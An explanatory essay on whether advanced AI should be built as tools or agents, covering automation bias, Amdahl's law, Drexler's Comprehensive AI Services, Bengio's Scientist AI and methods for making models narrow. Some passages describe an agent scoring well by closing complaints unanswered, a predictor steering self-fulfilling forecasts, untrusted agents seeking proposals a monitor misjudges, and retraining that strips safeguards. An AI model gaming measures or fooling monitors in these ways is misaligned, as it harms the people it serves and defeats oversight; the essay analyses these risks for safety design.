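Karnofsky's safety argument depends on somebody reading the advice critically. That becomes less likely as the advice improves, because a person who finds nothing wrong a hundred times in a row has little reason to check the next case carefully.

Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect in a 2023 experiment with 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to about 46%. All of them could overrule the suggestion, so the system was a tool in Karnofsky's sense.

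Relying on advice may also weaken the skill needed to check it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one growth 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

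Keeping a person involved can even make the results worse. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, describes a similar pattern in "advanced chess", where people play with a program's help. According to Gwern, the human partner at first added a great deal by choosing among the program's suggestions, but from about 2007 teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

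This evidence weakens the case for tools but doesn't eliminate it. A warning has no effect if nobody reads it, but a system that waits for approval still lets somebody stop it, which may matter most in the rare case that looks obviously wrong. Employers can also keep reviewers alert. Airport security does this by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners examine, so that attentive screeners regularly find something.

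### How much a person slows the work

Gwern gives two reasons to expect agents to displace tools, and the simpler one is economic. A rule from computer engineering called Amdahl's law describes how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If people account for a fraction *h* of the original time and the machine's part becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

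1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

Suppose an office spends 20 minutes on each application, 10 preparing a decision and 10 having a person check it. A machine that prepares decisions ten times as fast would cut the total to 11 minutes, making the process about 1.8 times as fast. Even if preparation took no time, the 10 minutes of checking would remain, so the office could at most double its speed.

| Human share of the original time | Speed-up if the machine's part is 10 times as fast | Greatest possible speed-up |
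|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 100 |

As the machine improves, the human check takes up a larger share of the time each task needs, so an employer gains more by removing it. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where a firm that waited for human approval would always be slower than its competitors. But removing the person is also risky. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes because of faulty software, before its staff could work out what was wrong.

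Amdahl's law limits the time for each application, not the total number the office can handle. If the time per application is unimportant, the office can hire more checkers and has to decide whether they are worth their wages. It can also check only some of the decisions. With the fast machine and a random check on one application in five, the average work per application falls from 11 minutes to three. Suppose the machine makes 20 mistakes per thousand applications and a checker catches 90% of the ones she sees. Checking everything lets two mistakes through, while checking a fifth of the applications lets through about 16. The office would work nearly four times as fast but make about eight times as many errors. It could do better by checking the applications most likely to be wrong, if it can identify them.

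A third option is to have a machine check the work. Putera quotes an account of a team of AI agents that wrote out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in just under two weeks, producing about six billion tokens (word fragments). No person could have reviewed that much text. The agents wrote the proof for Lean, a program that verifies every logical step, and another program confirmed that they had proved the intended theorem. Most offices have no equivalent of Lean, because no program can verify judgments such as whether a refund was fair.

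Gwern adds that people rarely want advice for its own sake. A traveller asks for directions because he wants to arrive, so a car that drives him there is better than one that only gives directions. Tallinn made a similar point in 2011 when he asked Karnofsky whether competing groups would face strong pressure to cut the time their machines spent waiting for a person. Karnofsky agreed but thought it hardly mattered, because the first reckless group to switch on such a machine would probably win anyway.

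### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be better at thinking. A system learns faster if it can decide what to look at, which example to study next and how long to work on a problem.

Suppose a program has to find a material's melting point, which is between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. Each test shows whether a sample melts at a given temperature. If somebody picks the temperatures at random, the program needs roughly 1,000 tests. If the program can choose each temperature after seeing the last result, it can halve the range every time and needs ten. In general, the number of tests falls from about 1/*ε* to about log₂(1/*ε*), where *ε* is the acceptable error as a fraction of the range.

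Letting a system choose its own actions also helps with situations missing from the data. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a record of their work contains few examples of recovering from them, and a system trained only on that record can fail badly as soon as a situation isn't routine. A system that tries actions out will make those mistakes and learn from them. AlphaGo became superhuman only after it moved from predicting people's moves to playing against itself.

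But Gwern uses "action" broadly. Most of his examples take place inside the computer, such as giving more attention to one part of a picture or picking the next training example. A system can do all of that and still leave every action in the outside world to a person. In the melting-point example, the program could display the next temperature and a technician could run the test. The drop from 1,000 tests to ten comes from the program's choice of tests, and letting it operate the furnace would only save the technician's time. AlphaGo played its practice games in simulation, and the trained network can simply show a player good moves. The argument for letting a system act is stronger for tasks that no simulation captures well and that need many trials, such as handling unfamiliar objects with a robot arm.

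Gwern also offers a short proof that agents can always do at least as well as tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, and then it is a tool. If *T* is the set of things a tool may do and *A* is the larger set open to an agent, then for any measure of success *U*

max *U* over *A* ≥ max *U* over *T*.

The inequality holds for the best available choice, but a real system has to find that choice. Gwern acknowledges this by assuming that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and enough time to make up for losses from experimenting.

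The proof also assumes that *U* measures what the owner really wants. Suppose a company rates its complaints system by how many complaints it closes per hour, and that the options have these invented values:

| Option | Score on the company's measure | Real value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply for a person to approve | 5 | 5 |
| Send a good reply and a refund | 8 | 8 |
| Close the complaint unanswered | 10 | −20 |

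A tool that can only draft replies is worth 5 to the company. An agent with all three options will get the top score of 10, as the proof shows, but leave the company 20 worse off. Extra options make the result worse whenever they include a way to score well by doing harm. OpenAI tested its models for unauthorised actions, which are a failure of this kind.

### Barak's forklift

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, disagreed with Gwern about where an AI system's intelligence comes from. He accepted that agents are useful and that people will build them, but argued that training a model to predict a fixed collection of data converts computing power into capability better than anything else. Training requires trillions of small adjustments, too many to wait for a response from the world to each one. He called the resulting model an "intelligence forklift". By his account, prediction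 took 99.9% of the training computation for systems like GPT-3.5, and a small amount of further training turned the model into a chatbot or an agent.

This was a good description of the models of early 2023, and it counts against the idea that a system has to act to become intelligent. Developers now devote a larger share of training to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. When xAI introduced Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which this stage used about as much computation as the prediction stage. A computer can grade much of this practice, so the model still doesn't have to wait for results from the outside world.

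If Barak is right, tools are feasible but hard to keep as tools, because nearly all of the capability is already in the predictor and anyone who has it can build an agent with little extra work. Tallinn had warned Karnofsky that a trivial "master" program would be enough to turn a tool into a powerful agent, by repeatedly querying the tool for the next action and carrying it out. Karnofsky thought Tallinn was probably right.

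### What happened to the predictions

Before any of this could be tested on language models, Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he now took the risks of advanced AI much more seriously. A longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, explains that reinforcement learning had made him think effective agents might be easier to build than effective tools. He had also expected that people would generally be able to see how a program reached its answer, but deep learning seemed to make this very hard. He still saw some potential in the tool approach, and other researchers have since proposed designs meant to stay non-agentic even at high capability.

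The first widely useful general systems, such as GPT-3 and the original ChatGPT, turned out to be tools. The kind of master program Tallinn had described appeared in March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4, when the programmer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT. Auto-GPT prompted the model to break a goal into steps, carried them out and fed the results back for the next decision. It often got stuck in loops, but it showed that turning a tool into an agent took little code.

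Later that year, the participants in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* disagreed about who had been right. One thought AI was clearly heading for agents unless developers coordinated to prevent it. Another thought both sides were fairly wrong, because the models were much more general than the supporters of tools had expected but were also "extremely non-agentic". He had assumed a system would need more agency to become so capable.

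The companies settled part of the argument by deliberately building agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a book Yudkowsky co-wrote on the dangers of AI, lists some of their 2025 announcements. Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted in January that agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft devoted its developer conference to them. The page is advocacy, but it gives the same explanation Gwern had given, that users wanted agents and investors were excited about them. By late 2026, leading models such as GPT-6 Astra routinely worked as agents.

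Karnofsky was therefore right that very capable systems could exist as tools, and that developers could separate working out an answer from acting on it. He wrongly expected this separation to keep tools the usual form, when it also made them easy to convert into agents. Gwern correctly predicted the commercial pressure for agents. His claim that agents would be more intelligent than tools has held up less clearly, because training on prediction produced most of the early capability and reinforcement learning added to it later.

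### How many people use agents, and what they gain

Adoption was uneven in 2025. In a McKinsey survey of nearly 2,000 people that summer, 23% said their organisation was scaling up an agent system somewhere in the business, and another 39% said it had begun experimenting with one. No more than 10% were scaling up agents in any single function, such as marketing or IT. Anthropic found that the share of conversations in which users handed its Claude chatbot a whole task, with little back-and-forth, rose from 27% to 39% in about eight months. Companies that connected Claude to their own software delegated more, and 77% of their use was automation.

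Programming offers the best evidence on what people gain from agents, because it was the first office job in which agents became common. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on 246 real tasks in software they knew well. The developers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, though afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. The trial was small and used models that are now old. When METR tried to repeat it with newer models, the estimates suggested a speed-up, but METR considered them unreliable because many developers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI.

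Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, studied more than 10,000 developers in 2025. Those on teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more sets of code changes, but the time spent reviewing each set rose by 91%. Faros found no significant link between AI use and company-wide performance. These are correlations from a company with a product to sell, but they look very much like an example of Amdahl's law, with AI speeding up the writing of code and human review limiting the overall gain.

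Enthusiasts can take a small gain in final output as a reason to remove the reviewers, while sceptics can take it as evidence that much of the extra code was not worth writing. To find out who is right, a company has to measure more than the amount of code, for example how many working features reach customers and how many faults they contain. Agents had improved considerably by late 2026, so the size of these effects in 2025 is a poor guide to the present, but the bottleneck remains wherever people still have to approve the work.

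### Deciding action by action

A designer can decide separately for each kind of action whether a system should advise or act, although much of the argument about tools and agents treats a system as wholly one or the other. A great deal of useful autonomy has very tight limits. A commenter in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* listed pacemakers and aircraft autopilots among the machines that people already trusted to act, as evidence that tools would not remain tools for long. The same examples suggest that a machine can act on its own while being limited in what it can do. A pacemaker has to work without waiting for human approval, but it can only stimulate a heart.

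For routine actions, a rough calculation shows whether a human check is worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability that the system makes a mistake, *q* the probability that the checker catches it, *L* the loss if nobody does, and *c* the cost of checking. A check pays for itself when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose an agent that pays invoices gets 1% of them wrong, each mistake loses the whole payment, a human checker catches 80% of the mistakes, and each check costs $1. Checking is then worthwhile for payments above $125, so the company could let the agent pay smaller invoices alone and have a person approve the rest. If the checkers grow complacent and catch only 20% of the mistakes, the threshold rises to $500. Before accepting the higher threshold, the company should consider whether it would be cheaper to make the checkers attentive again.

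The calculation needs a known error rate and a loss that can be measured in money. It is little use for an action that nobody can undo, or for a system so new that its rare failures haven't happened yet. The mistakes may also be connected. A forged supplier record that misleads the agent once may mislead it a thousand times in an afternoon, each time for less than $125. A daily limit on total payments protects against that and barely slows the agent, because it interrupts the agent only when something unusual is happening.

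The hospital can treat its letters the same way. The software could forward routine letters on its own, since a department that receives the wrong one can send it back. When a letter appears to report an urgent test result, a day's delay could harm a patient, so the software could alert the likely department immediately and also send the letter to a clerk, who can catch a mistake without delaying the alert.

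## Getting broad usefulness without one general agent

Approving an AI's actions one at a time works well for sorting letters, but building a new hospital clinic takes many kinds of expertise and thousands of connected decisions. A general agent could handle all of it if the hospital gave it that goal and the freedom to pursue it. Two proposals aim for the same breadth without such an agent. K. Eric Drexler would divide the work among many limited services, while Yoshua Bengio would build one very knowledgeable model that only makes predictions.

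### Comprehensive AI Services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that a superintelligence need not be a single mind with goals. He observed that AI developers mostly produce services, which are systems that perform a bounded task on request, such as translating a page. Developing a new service is also a task, so AI can increasingly do that too. A collection of services that can supply a new one whenever somebody needs it has general intelligence as a whole, even if none of its parts does. Drexler called this model Comprehensive AI Services. He also expected AI tools to speed up AI research without any system having to rewrite itself.

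His scheme for design work shows how the services fit together. Applied to the clinic, with invented details, it might run as follows:

1. A conversation service takes the staff's wishes and sketches and turns them into a rough description, such as twelve consulting rooms close to the pharmacy.
2. A specification service turns the description into measurable requirements, including floor areas, escape routes and a maximum cost, and asks the staff about anything missing.
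3. One service proposes layouts, others simulate their cost, daylight and evacuation time, and another scores the results against the requirements. This cycle may run thousands of times.
4. A review service looks for hazards and for features that people usually dislike, such as a waiting room visible from the street.
5. The staff see several designs with their costs, benefits and risks. They choose one, change the requirements or reject them all.
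6. Once the clinic is open, records of how it performs go to the services that develop the simulators, which use them to improve the next version.

The goals in this scheme are the requirements for one clinic, and they expire when the job ends. No service is tasked with getting the clinic built, so none would score better by misleading the planning office. Memory is kept in a shared library of designs and in the developers' records, while the staff and the planning office retain authority. Drexler expects efficiency to help keep services to their tasks, because a service that spends computation on anything else costs more to run.

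The adviser in step 5 could still manipulate the staff, as Yudkowsky feared. Drexler's answer depends on how developers score the advice. Suppose design A is worth 10 to the hospital and design B is worth 8, and after reading fair descriptions the staff would adopt A 50% of the time and B 90% of the time. If developers score the adviser on the actual outcome, A scores 5 on average and B scores 7.2, and a flattering description raises either score. If they instead score each design on its value if adopted, A scores 10 and B scores 8, however the adviser describes them. Drexler concedes that vendors competing for customers may still sell the most appealing advice.

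He applies the same approach to curing cancer, a standard example of a goal that a powerful agent might pursue by kidnapping test subjects. Cancer research consists of many separate jobs, and the law already requires people to approve experiments on patients. Drexler accepts that machines will take over decisions that must be made quickly, such as those in missile defence, but he expects people to keep making the strategic ones. A system that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options, and people can choose from a short list quickly. But they may not use this authority well, as the example of the radiologists who accepted wrong advice suggests.

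### What language models changed

Drexler revisited his scheme after the release of GPT-4, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He still thinks his scheme fits, because developers adapt the general model to particular jobs through fine-tuning and instructions. A service can therefore be a role with a limited task and information, and one model can fill many such roles.

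He also concedes that language models significantly, though not decisively, weaken his earlier argument that packing many functions into one system only hides the complexity. He now thinks general agents are easier to build than he had believed, and he expects that somebody will build them. But he knows of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent is more valuable or safer than an equally capable group of task-focused ones.

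Using the same model in every role makes the design cheaper but removes one of its protections. A program that can only simulate daylight cannot order building materials, whatever it is connected to, but a language model in the same role might if someone mistakenly gave it the ordering system's password. The language model's limits depend on its permissions, which are easier to change than its abilities.

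### Whether the services would stay separate

Limited services can form an agent if someone connects them in a loop. Suppose the hospital adds a planning service that decides which projects to start, an ordering service that hires builders, and a review service that scores the plans by the hospital's annual income. Each has a bounded task, but together they choose actions, store the results and adjust their behaviour towards a lasting goal. Drexler points out that a group of competing services need not behave like one agent with a single goal. This is true of a market with rival suppliers, but it offers little reassurance when one owner has tuned the whole loop for one result. Drexler lists avoiding agent-like behaviour among the problems that need further study.

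Another objection is that a single integrated system may work better, because services lose information when they pass work to each other. OpenAI's early voice assistant used one model to turn speech into text, another to write a reply and a third to read it aloud. The middle model never received the speaker's tone of voice, and replies took 5.4 seconds on average with GPT-4. In 2024 OpenAI replaced all three with GPT-4o, a single model that could respond to tone and replied in about a third of a second. Separate services are easier to inspect, so a buyer may have to choose between a system that is easier to inspect and one that performs better.

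Where integration works better, competition will favour it, adding to the general commercial pressure towards agents. Some customers also want an open-ended result. Someone who wants more money and doesn't care how the system earns it has a reason to prefer one agent to a catalogue of services. Drexler accepts that advanced services would make dangerous agents easier to build. He hopes people would by then have equally advanced services for advice and security, but these would help only if defenders got them in time and used them.

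Products with several agents have adopted part of Drexler's scheme. In 2025 Anthropic described a research product in which a lead agent divides up a question and other agents search for the answers in parallel. On the company's own test, the product did 90% better than the lead agent's model working alone. It also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. On another test, Anthropic found that token use accounted for 80% of the variation in performance, so extra computation, rather than the division of labour, may explain much of the gain.

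Cognition, which sells a programming agent, warned developers against such teams in the same month, because agents working separately make incompatible assumptions. If two agents build a copy of the game Flappy Bird, one may draw a Super Mario-style background and the other a bird that doesn't match it. Models have improved since then, but Cognition and Anthropic disagreed about how to divide work, and neither proposed removing the agent in charge. Anthropic's lead agent holds the overall goal, stores the plan and decides what happens next. The product divides labour as Drexler suggested, but in its goals and authority it is still a general agent with assistants.

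### The Scientist AI

Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, wants to remove the agent in charge by building a model that has no goals to pursue. He and a dozen co-authors proposed this "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It has a world model, which produces possible explanations of the data, and an inference machine, which uses them to answer questions. Because several explanations usually fit the same observations, the system keeps many of them, gives more weight to those that are simple and fit the data, and averages their predictions. With data *D*, the probability of answer *y* to question *x* is

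*P*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = Σ *P*(*T* | *D*) × *P*(*y* | *x*, *T*),

where the sum runs over all the explanations, or theories, *T*. The weight *P*(*T* | *D*) is proportional to *P*(*T*) × *P*(*D* | *T*), which is the theory's probability before the data arrived multiplied by the probability it gave to those data.

Suppose 3 of the 20 volunteers in a drug trial show signs of liver strain, and a doctor asks whether it is safe to double the dose. With invented figures and only two explanations, the calculation looks like this:

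| | The drug is harmless | The drug strains the liver |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the trial | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| Chance of liver strain per volunteer | 5% | 20% |
| Probability of exactly 3 cases in 20 | 0.060 | 0.205 |
| Probability after the trial | 0.723 | 0.277 |
| Risk of serious injury at double the dose | 0.1% | 10% |

The averaged risk is 0.723 × 0.1% + 0.277 × 10%, or about 2.8%. A system that kept only the likelier explanation would report 0.1% and could lead the doctor into a serious mistake. But averaging helps only if the harmful explanation is on the list, and no real system can list every possible explanation. The same table could guide research, since the best next experiment is one where the two explanations predict clearly different results. For example, the researchers might take the three volunteers off the drug and see whether they recover.

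### Predicting without preferring an outcome

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, trace agency to intelligence, goals and the means to affect the world. They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. Withholding the means to act is easy, but ensuring that a model has no goals is harder, because developers train language models on text written by people, who have many goals.

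LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio launched in 2025 to develop the design, would start by relabelling the training data. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, software would record measurements, program outputs and proven mathematics as facts, and everything else as something that somebody said. For example, a forecast that the world will warm by at least 1.5°C by 2035 would enter the data as a claim by a named source in a particular context, and the model would have to estimate separately whether it is true. The relabelling is meant to make the model explain what people say rather than imitate it.

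The training must also avoid rewarding the model for the effects of its predictions, such as a bank failure that its own forecast caused. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes preventing this by training its Predictor model on a fixed set of data. Developers could not reward the model or choose between versions of it based on what happened after they released a prediction. They could add those events to the data for a later version, but only as further observations.

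Bengio and colleagues illustrate the danger with a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. Publishing a forecast makes the predicted step more likely, so any forecast between 25% and 75% proves accurate. A predictor could then steer the marker to +5 without losing accuracy, by leaning towards "right" below that point and "left" above it. They therefore require the training to treat equally likely futures alike, which here means swapping left and right must make no difference. This prevents the training from favouring +5 over −5. It doesn't rule out all steering, because the training could still favour 0, which the swap leaves unchanged.

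Forecasts can also change events even when nobody is trying to influence them. If a published 5% chance of a bank failure keeps customers calm and a published 90% chance starts a run, either forecast may prove correct. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between them to the scaffold, the ordinary software around the Predictor, which has to follow written rules that people can audit. A rule might, for example, select the forecast that leads to less harm. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), a paper on such forecasts, also notes that this moves the problem from the Predictor to the scaffold. Somebody still has to decide which outcome the rules should favor, but others can inspect that decision.

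### What the 2026 paper assumes and argues

The rules for training do not by themselves prove that a developer will get a safe Predictor, because training involves chance and never reaches perfection. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even with a safety check, raises the odds of some specified harm beyond an agreed limit. Their main theorem states that at any point in training

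probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among all possible untrained Predictors with the same error on the training objective. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

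The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on whether *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm would need many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and would have to approve 10,000 bad ones to harm 100 users over 100 critical replies each. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make them all. They offer this only as an illustration. Independence is doubtful, because one false belief about how depression develops could cause thousands of the errors. They concede that *R* could be much larger if the training objective hardly penalises the dangerous errors.

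They expect *C* to be small because nothing in the training rewards harmful results, so training could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. Nobody can calculate either number directly. Testers could refute a claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar errors, but finding none would not prove the claim.

The wider argument also rests on several assumptions:

- The labels reliably separate facts from claims, and nobody has chosen the data or the starting probabilities to produce a harmful result.
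- The model can represent a correct explanation of the world, and more data would keep revealing more about it.
- The training objective is lowest only when the Predictor gives the probabilities that the data justify.
- The safety check would keep the total risk within the limit if those probabilities were exactly right. This is not automatic, because many releases with a small risk can add up to a large one.

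Much of the case remains informal. Bengio and colleagues set requirements for the relabelling software but give no complete method. They argue, without proof, that the Predictor will interpret factual sentences as people intend them. Their accuracy results apply as data and computing power grow without limit. They accept that a network may contain knowledge it cannot express in words. The guarantee doesn't cover misuse, mistakes caused by missing data, or several Predictors working together.

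The paper does not test a trained Predictor, leaving that to future work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, presents a mathematical framework rather than a working system. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2022 program by Deleu and others as an early implementation; it estimates the probabilities of competing causal diagrams. Members of the group also published an experiment in 2026 showing that language models can recognise noise added to their internal activity. The result is relevant to whether models can tell that they are in training, but the experiment used existing language models, so it provides little evidence about whether the new design works. According to Particle.news' *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to build non-agentic ‘Scientist AI’ as a guardrail*, LawZero began with nearly $30 million in donations and planned to validate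 the design on open-source models.

### Checking agents and using other software

The Predictor could also help control agents that other companies build. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor would estimate the likely consequences, and separate controls would decide whether to allow the installation. The check that Bengio and colleagues describe compares the odds of harm with and without the action, and blocks the action if it increases the odds too much. In the drug example, if the risk of serious injury at the present dose were 0.5%, doubling the dose would multiply the odds by nearly six. A check that allowed at most a threefold increase would block the higher dose.

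This rule assumes that doing nothing is safe. A patient with a fatal illness may need the higher dose, and Bengio and colleagues say such cases require a separate analysis. A bigger problem is that an untrustworthy agent may search for proposals that the Predictor wrongly rates as harmless. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover adversarial queries, although checking untrusted agents is one of the main uses they propose. They expect the labels to help, because an instruction hidden in a document would enter the system as something somebody wrote, not as a command. This is a reasonable hope, but only testing can show how well the labels work.

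The Predictor may use databases, simulations and other outside software only to make its current answer more accurate, and it may use the results only as information for that answer. New documents must go through the labelling process before the Predictor uses them. If a learned component chooses which software to use, its developers must reward it for better predictions and never for effects in the world. For example, the Predictor could search a database of drug trials, but developers could not train it to make the searches that most often led a regulator to approve the drug.

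Someone could still build an agent around the Predictor with a master program of the kind Tallinn described. Bengio and colleagues accept this and place any such agency in the scaffold, where people can inspect the goal. Their theorem doesn't cover the safety of the resulting agent.

### How the two designs compare

Both designs limit autonomy rather than breadth, so neither is narrow in the ordinary sense. An AI system with expert knowledge of virology that only answered questions would fit either design, and Aguirre's worry about such a system would still apply.

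| | Comprehensive AI Services | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Generality** | Any task for which a service exists or developers can make one | Any question about whether a statement is true |
| **Autonomy** | Services may act within a task, and people make the broad decisions | The Predictor only estimates probabilities, and people or the scaffold act |
| **Maturity** | Many parts are on sale, often under the direction of a general agent | A formal proposal, with tests of the full design still to come |
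| **Main costs** | Connecting and testing services, and repeated work | Relabelling data, new training and many estimates per answer |

The cost of the Scientist AI is especially hard to predict. Bengio and colleagues do not want to start from an existing language model, so a developer would have to train a new model. They argue that it could in principle match ordinary models with the same data and computing power, but nobody has shown this. Running it could also take a lot of computing power. Suppose each estimate averages over 20 explanations, and each explanation requires the model to evaluate five statements and then the final answer. Checking one action requires two estimates, one with the action and one without it, so it takes 240 evaluations. That may be practical for a decision about a drug dose but not for every click an agent makes.

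A developer could combine the designs by using a Predictor as the review service in step 4 of the clinic project. The hospital could set up most other steps with models already on the market, as long as its staff made the final choice and no lead agent could order the building work.

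## Building a narrow system and testing that it is narrow

Buyers may have trouble finding a narrow system, because many products sold for a single task are general models with some fine-tuning or an added instruction, such as "answer only questions about our airline".

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well instructions confine a model to one job. They gave 20 openly available language models instructions for 21 jobs, then asked them questions that did and did not belong to the job. On average, the models failed to refuse about 12% of the plainly off-topic questions and most of those disguised as on-topic. Newer models may follow instructions better, but a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

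Fine-tuning often changes less than buyers assume. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and rarely alters them. Similarly, retraining the last layer of the chess model Maia-2 recovered most of the good moves that its beginner setting had hidden.

### Training only on the task's own data

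The most direct way to make a narrow model is to train it from the start on only its task. DeepMind did this with AlphaZero, and a driving system doesn't need training on unrelated material such as novels. This is harder with language models. Even Bloomberg, which wanted a model for finance, took nearly half of its training text from outside finance.

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) uses an artificial problem to show how narrow data can fall short. A network receives a row of 64 zeros and ones and must output whether certain positions contain an odd or even number of ones. Four simple tasks each involve four positions, and a hard task combines all 16. The hard task gives the network almost no clues, because changing any one of the 16 digits reverses the answer, so a network that has found 15 of the positions still does no better than guessing.

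Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the hard task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples. When they mixed in the four simple tasks, 27 of 40 learned it, probably because a network can solve the simple tasks first and then combine the answers. They call the problem "fairly contrived" and do not know how often real tasks resemble it. But if a real skill does depend on simpler ones in this way, the developer has to train on those too, and the resulting model will be able to do more than its job requires.

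### Leaving material out of the training data

A developer who needs broad training data can still remove the part that teaches a dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology that could help someone make a weapon, using harmless specialist knowledge as a stand-in for the dangerous kind.

Their filter has two stages. A word search looks for specialist terms and passes about 92% of documents without further checks. A small classifier then checks the remaining documents and removes those it rates as too close to the unwanted subject. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document the word search catches.

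They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered data. On the standard multiple-choice test, a model could get 46% right just by picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model judged each answer separately, and the filtered models did about as well as chance on it. They found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

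The filtered models also resisted learning the missing material when the researchers retrained them on 300 million tokens of it over 10,000 steps. Earlier methods tried to suppress such knowledge after training, and retraining could usually undo them within a few hundred steps. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when the unwanted subject comes up. It quickly stopped working when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, so a customer could remove the safeguard by accident.

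Filtering does not stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. The filtered models did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped here, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the passage. The models were also small and had not been trained to hold a conversation.

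O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from few documents, but works poorly for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without any special knowledge. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers.

### Removing skills from a trained model

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so a developer may prefer to start with a general model and cut away what the task does not need. Pruning removes parts of a network, such as individual neurons. To decide which, Michaud and colleagues give each part *g* the score

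*s* = |average error with *g* − average error without *g*|,

measured on examples of the wanted task. They remove the parts with the lowest scores and then train the network a little more to repair the damage.

This would work perfectly if each skill had its own neurons. In the networks trained on the artificial problem, the skills often overlapped. The researchers tried to keep one skill and remove another, but after pruning as far as they could, a short period of retraining often brought back part of the unwanted skill. They got better results by first training the network to reduce

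error on the wanted task + *λ* Σ ‖*θ*_*g*‖,

where ‖*θ*_*g*‖ measures the size of all the parameters in part *g*, and *λ* sets how heavily size counts. Because every part now has a cost, training shrinks those that the wanted task can do without. After this treatment the researchers could no longer recover the unwanted skill.

In distillation, a developer trains a small new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. If the teacher gives answer *y* the probability *p*(*y*) and the student gives it *q*(*y*), training reduces

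Σ *p*(*y*) log(*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)),

which is zero when the two agree. A student that starts with random parameters and sees the teacher's outputs for only one task has little chance to learn anything else. O'Brien and colleagues cite an early test by Lee and colleagues, who combined distillation with filtered data and got models that withstood up to 500 steps of retraining, though none had more than 500 million parameters. The student's starting point matters. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a teacher with a fondness for owls could pass it on through lists of numbers, but the effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models.

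Michaud and colleagues compared pruning with distillation and training from scratch. Only pruned networks regularly recognised handwritten even digits with 97% accuracy using fewer than 25 hidden neurons. For a language model predicting Python code, pruning needed less data than the other methods to reach a given quality at a given size. Surprisingly, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those with the lowest importance scores, after some further training. The model's knowledge of Python was apparently spread throughout the network.

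The researchers did not test what else their digit and Python models could still do. Their experiments therefore show how to make a general model smaller while keeping one skill, which is useful, but not whether the smaller models were narrow.

### Fixed rules around an agent

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and restrict its outputs and actions. If a letter-sorting system can only output one of twelve department names, it cannot explain chemistry, even if the model inside it otherwise could. An agent must be able to do more than that, but ordinary program code can still check each action before it happens. For example, before an airline's AI agent cancels a ticket, the code can confirm that the ticket belongs to the customer and that the flight has not left.

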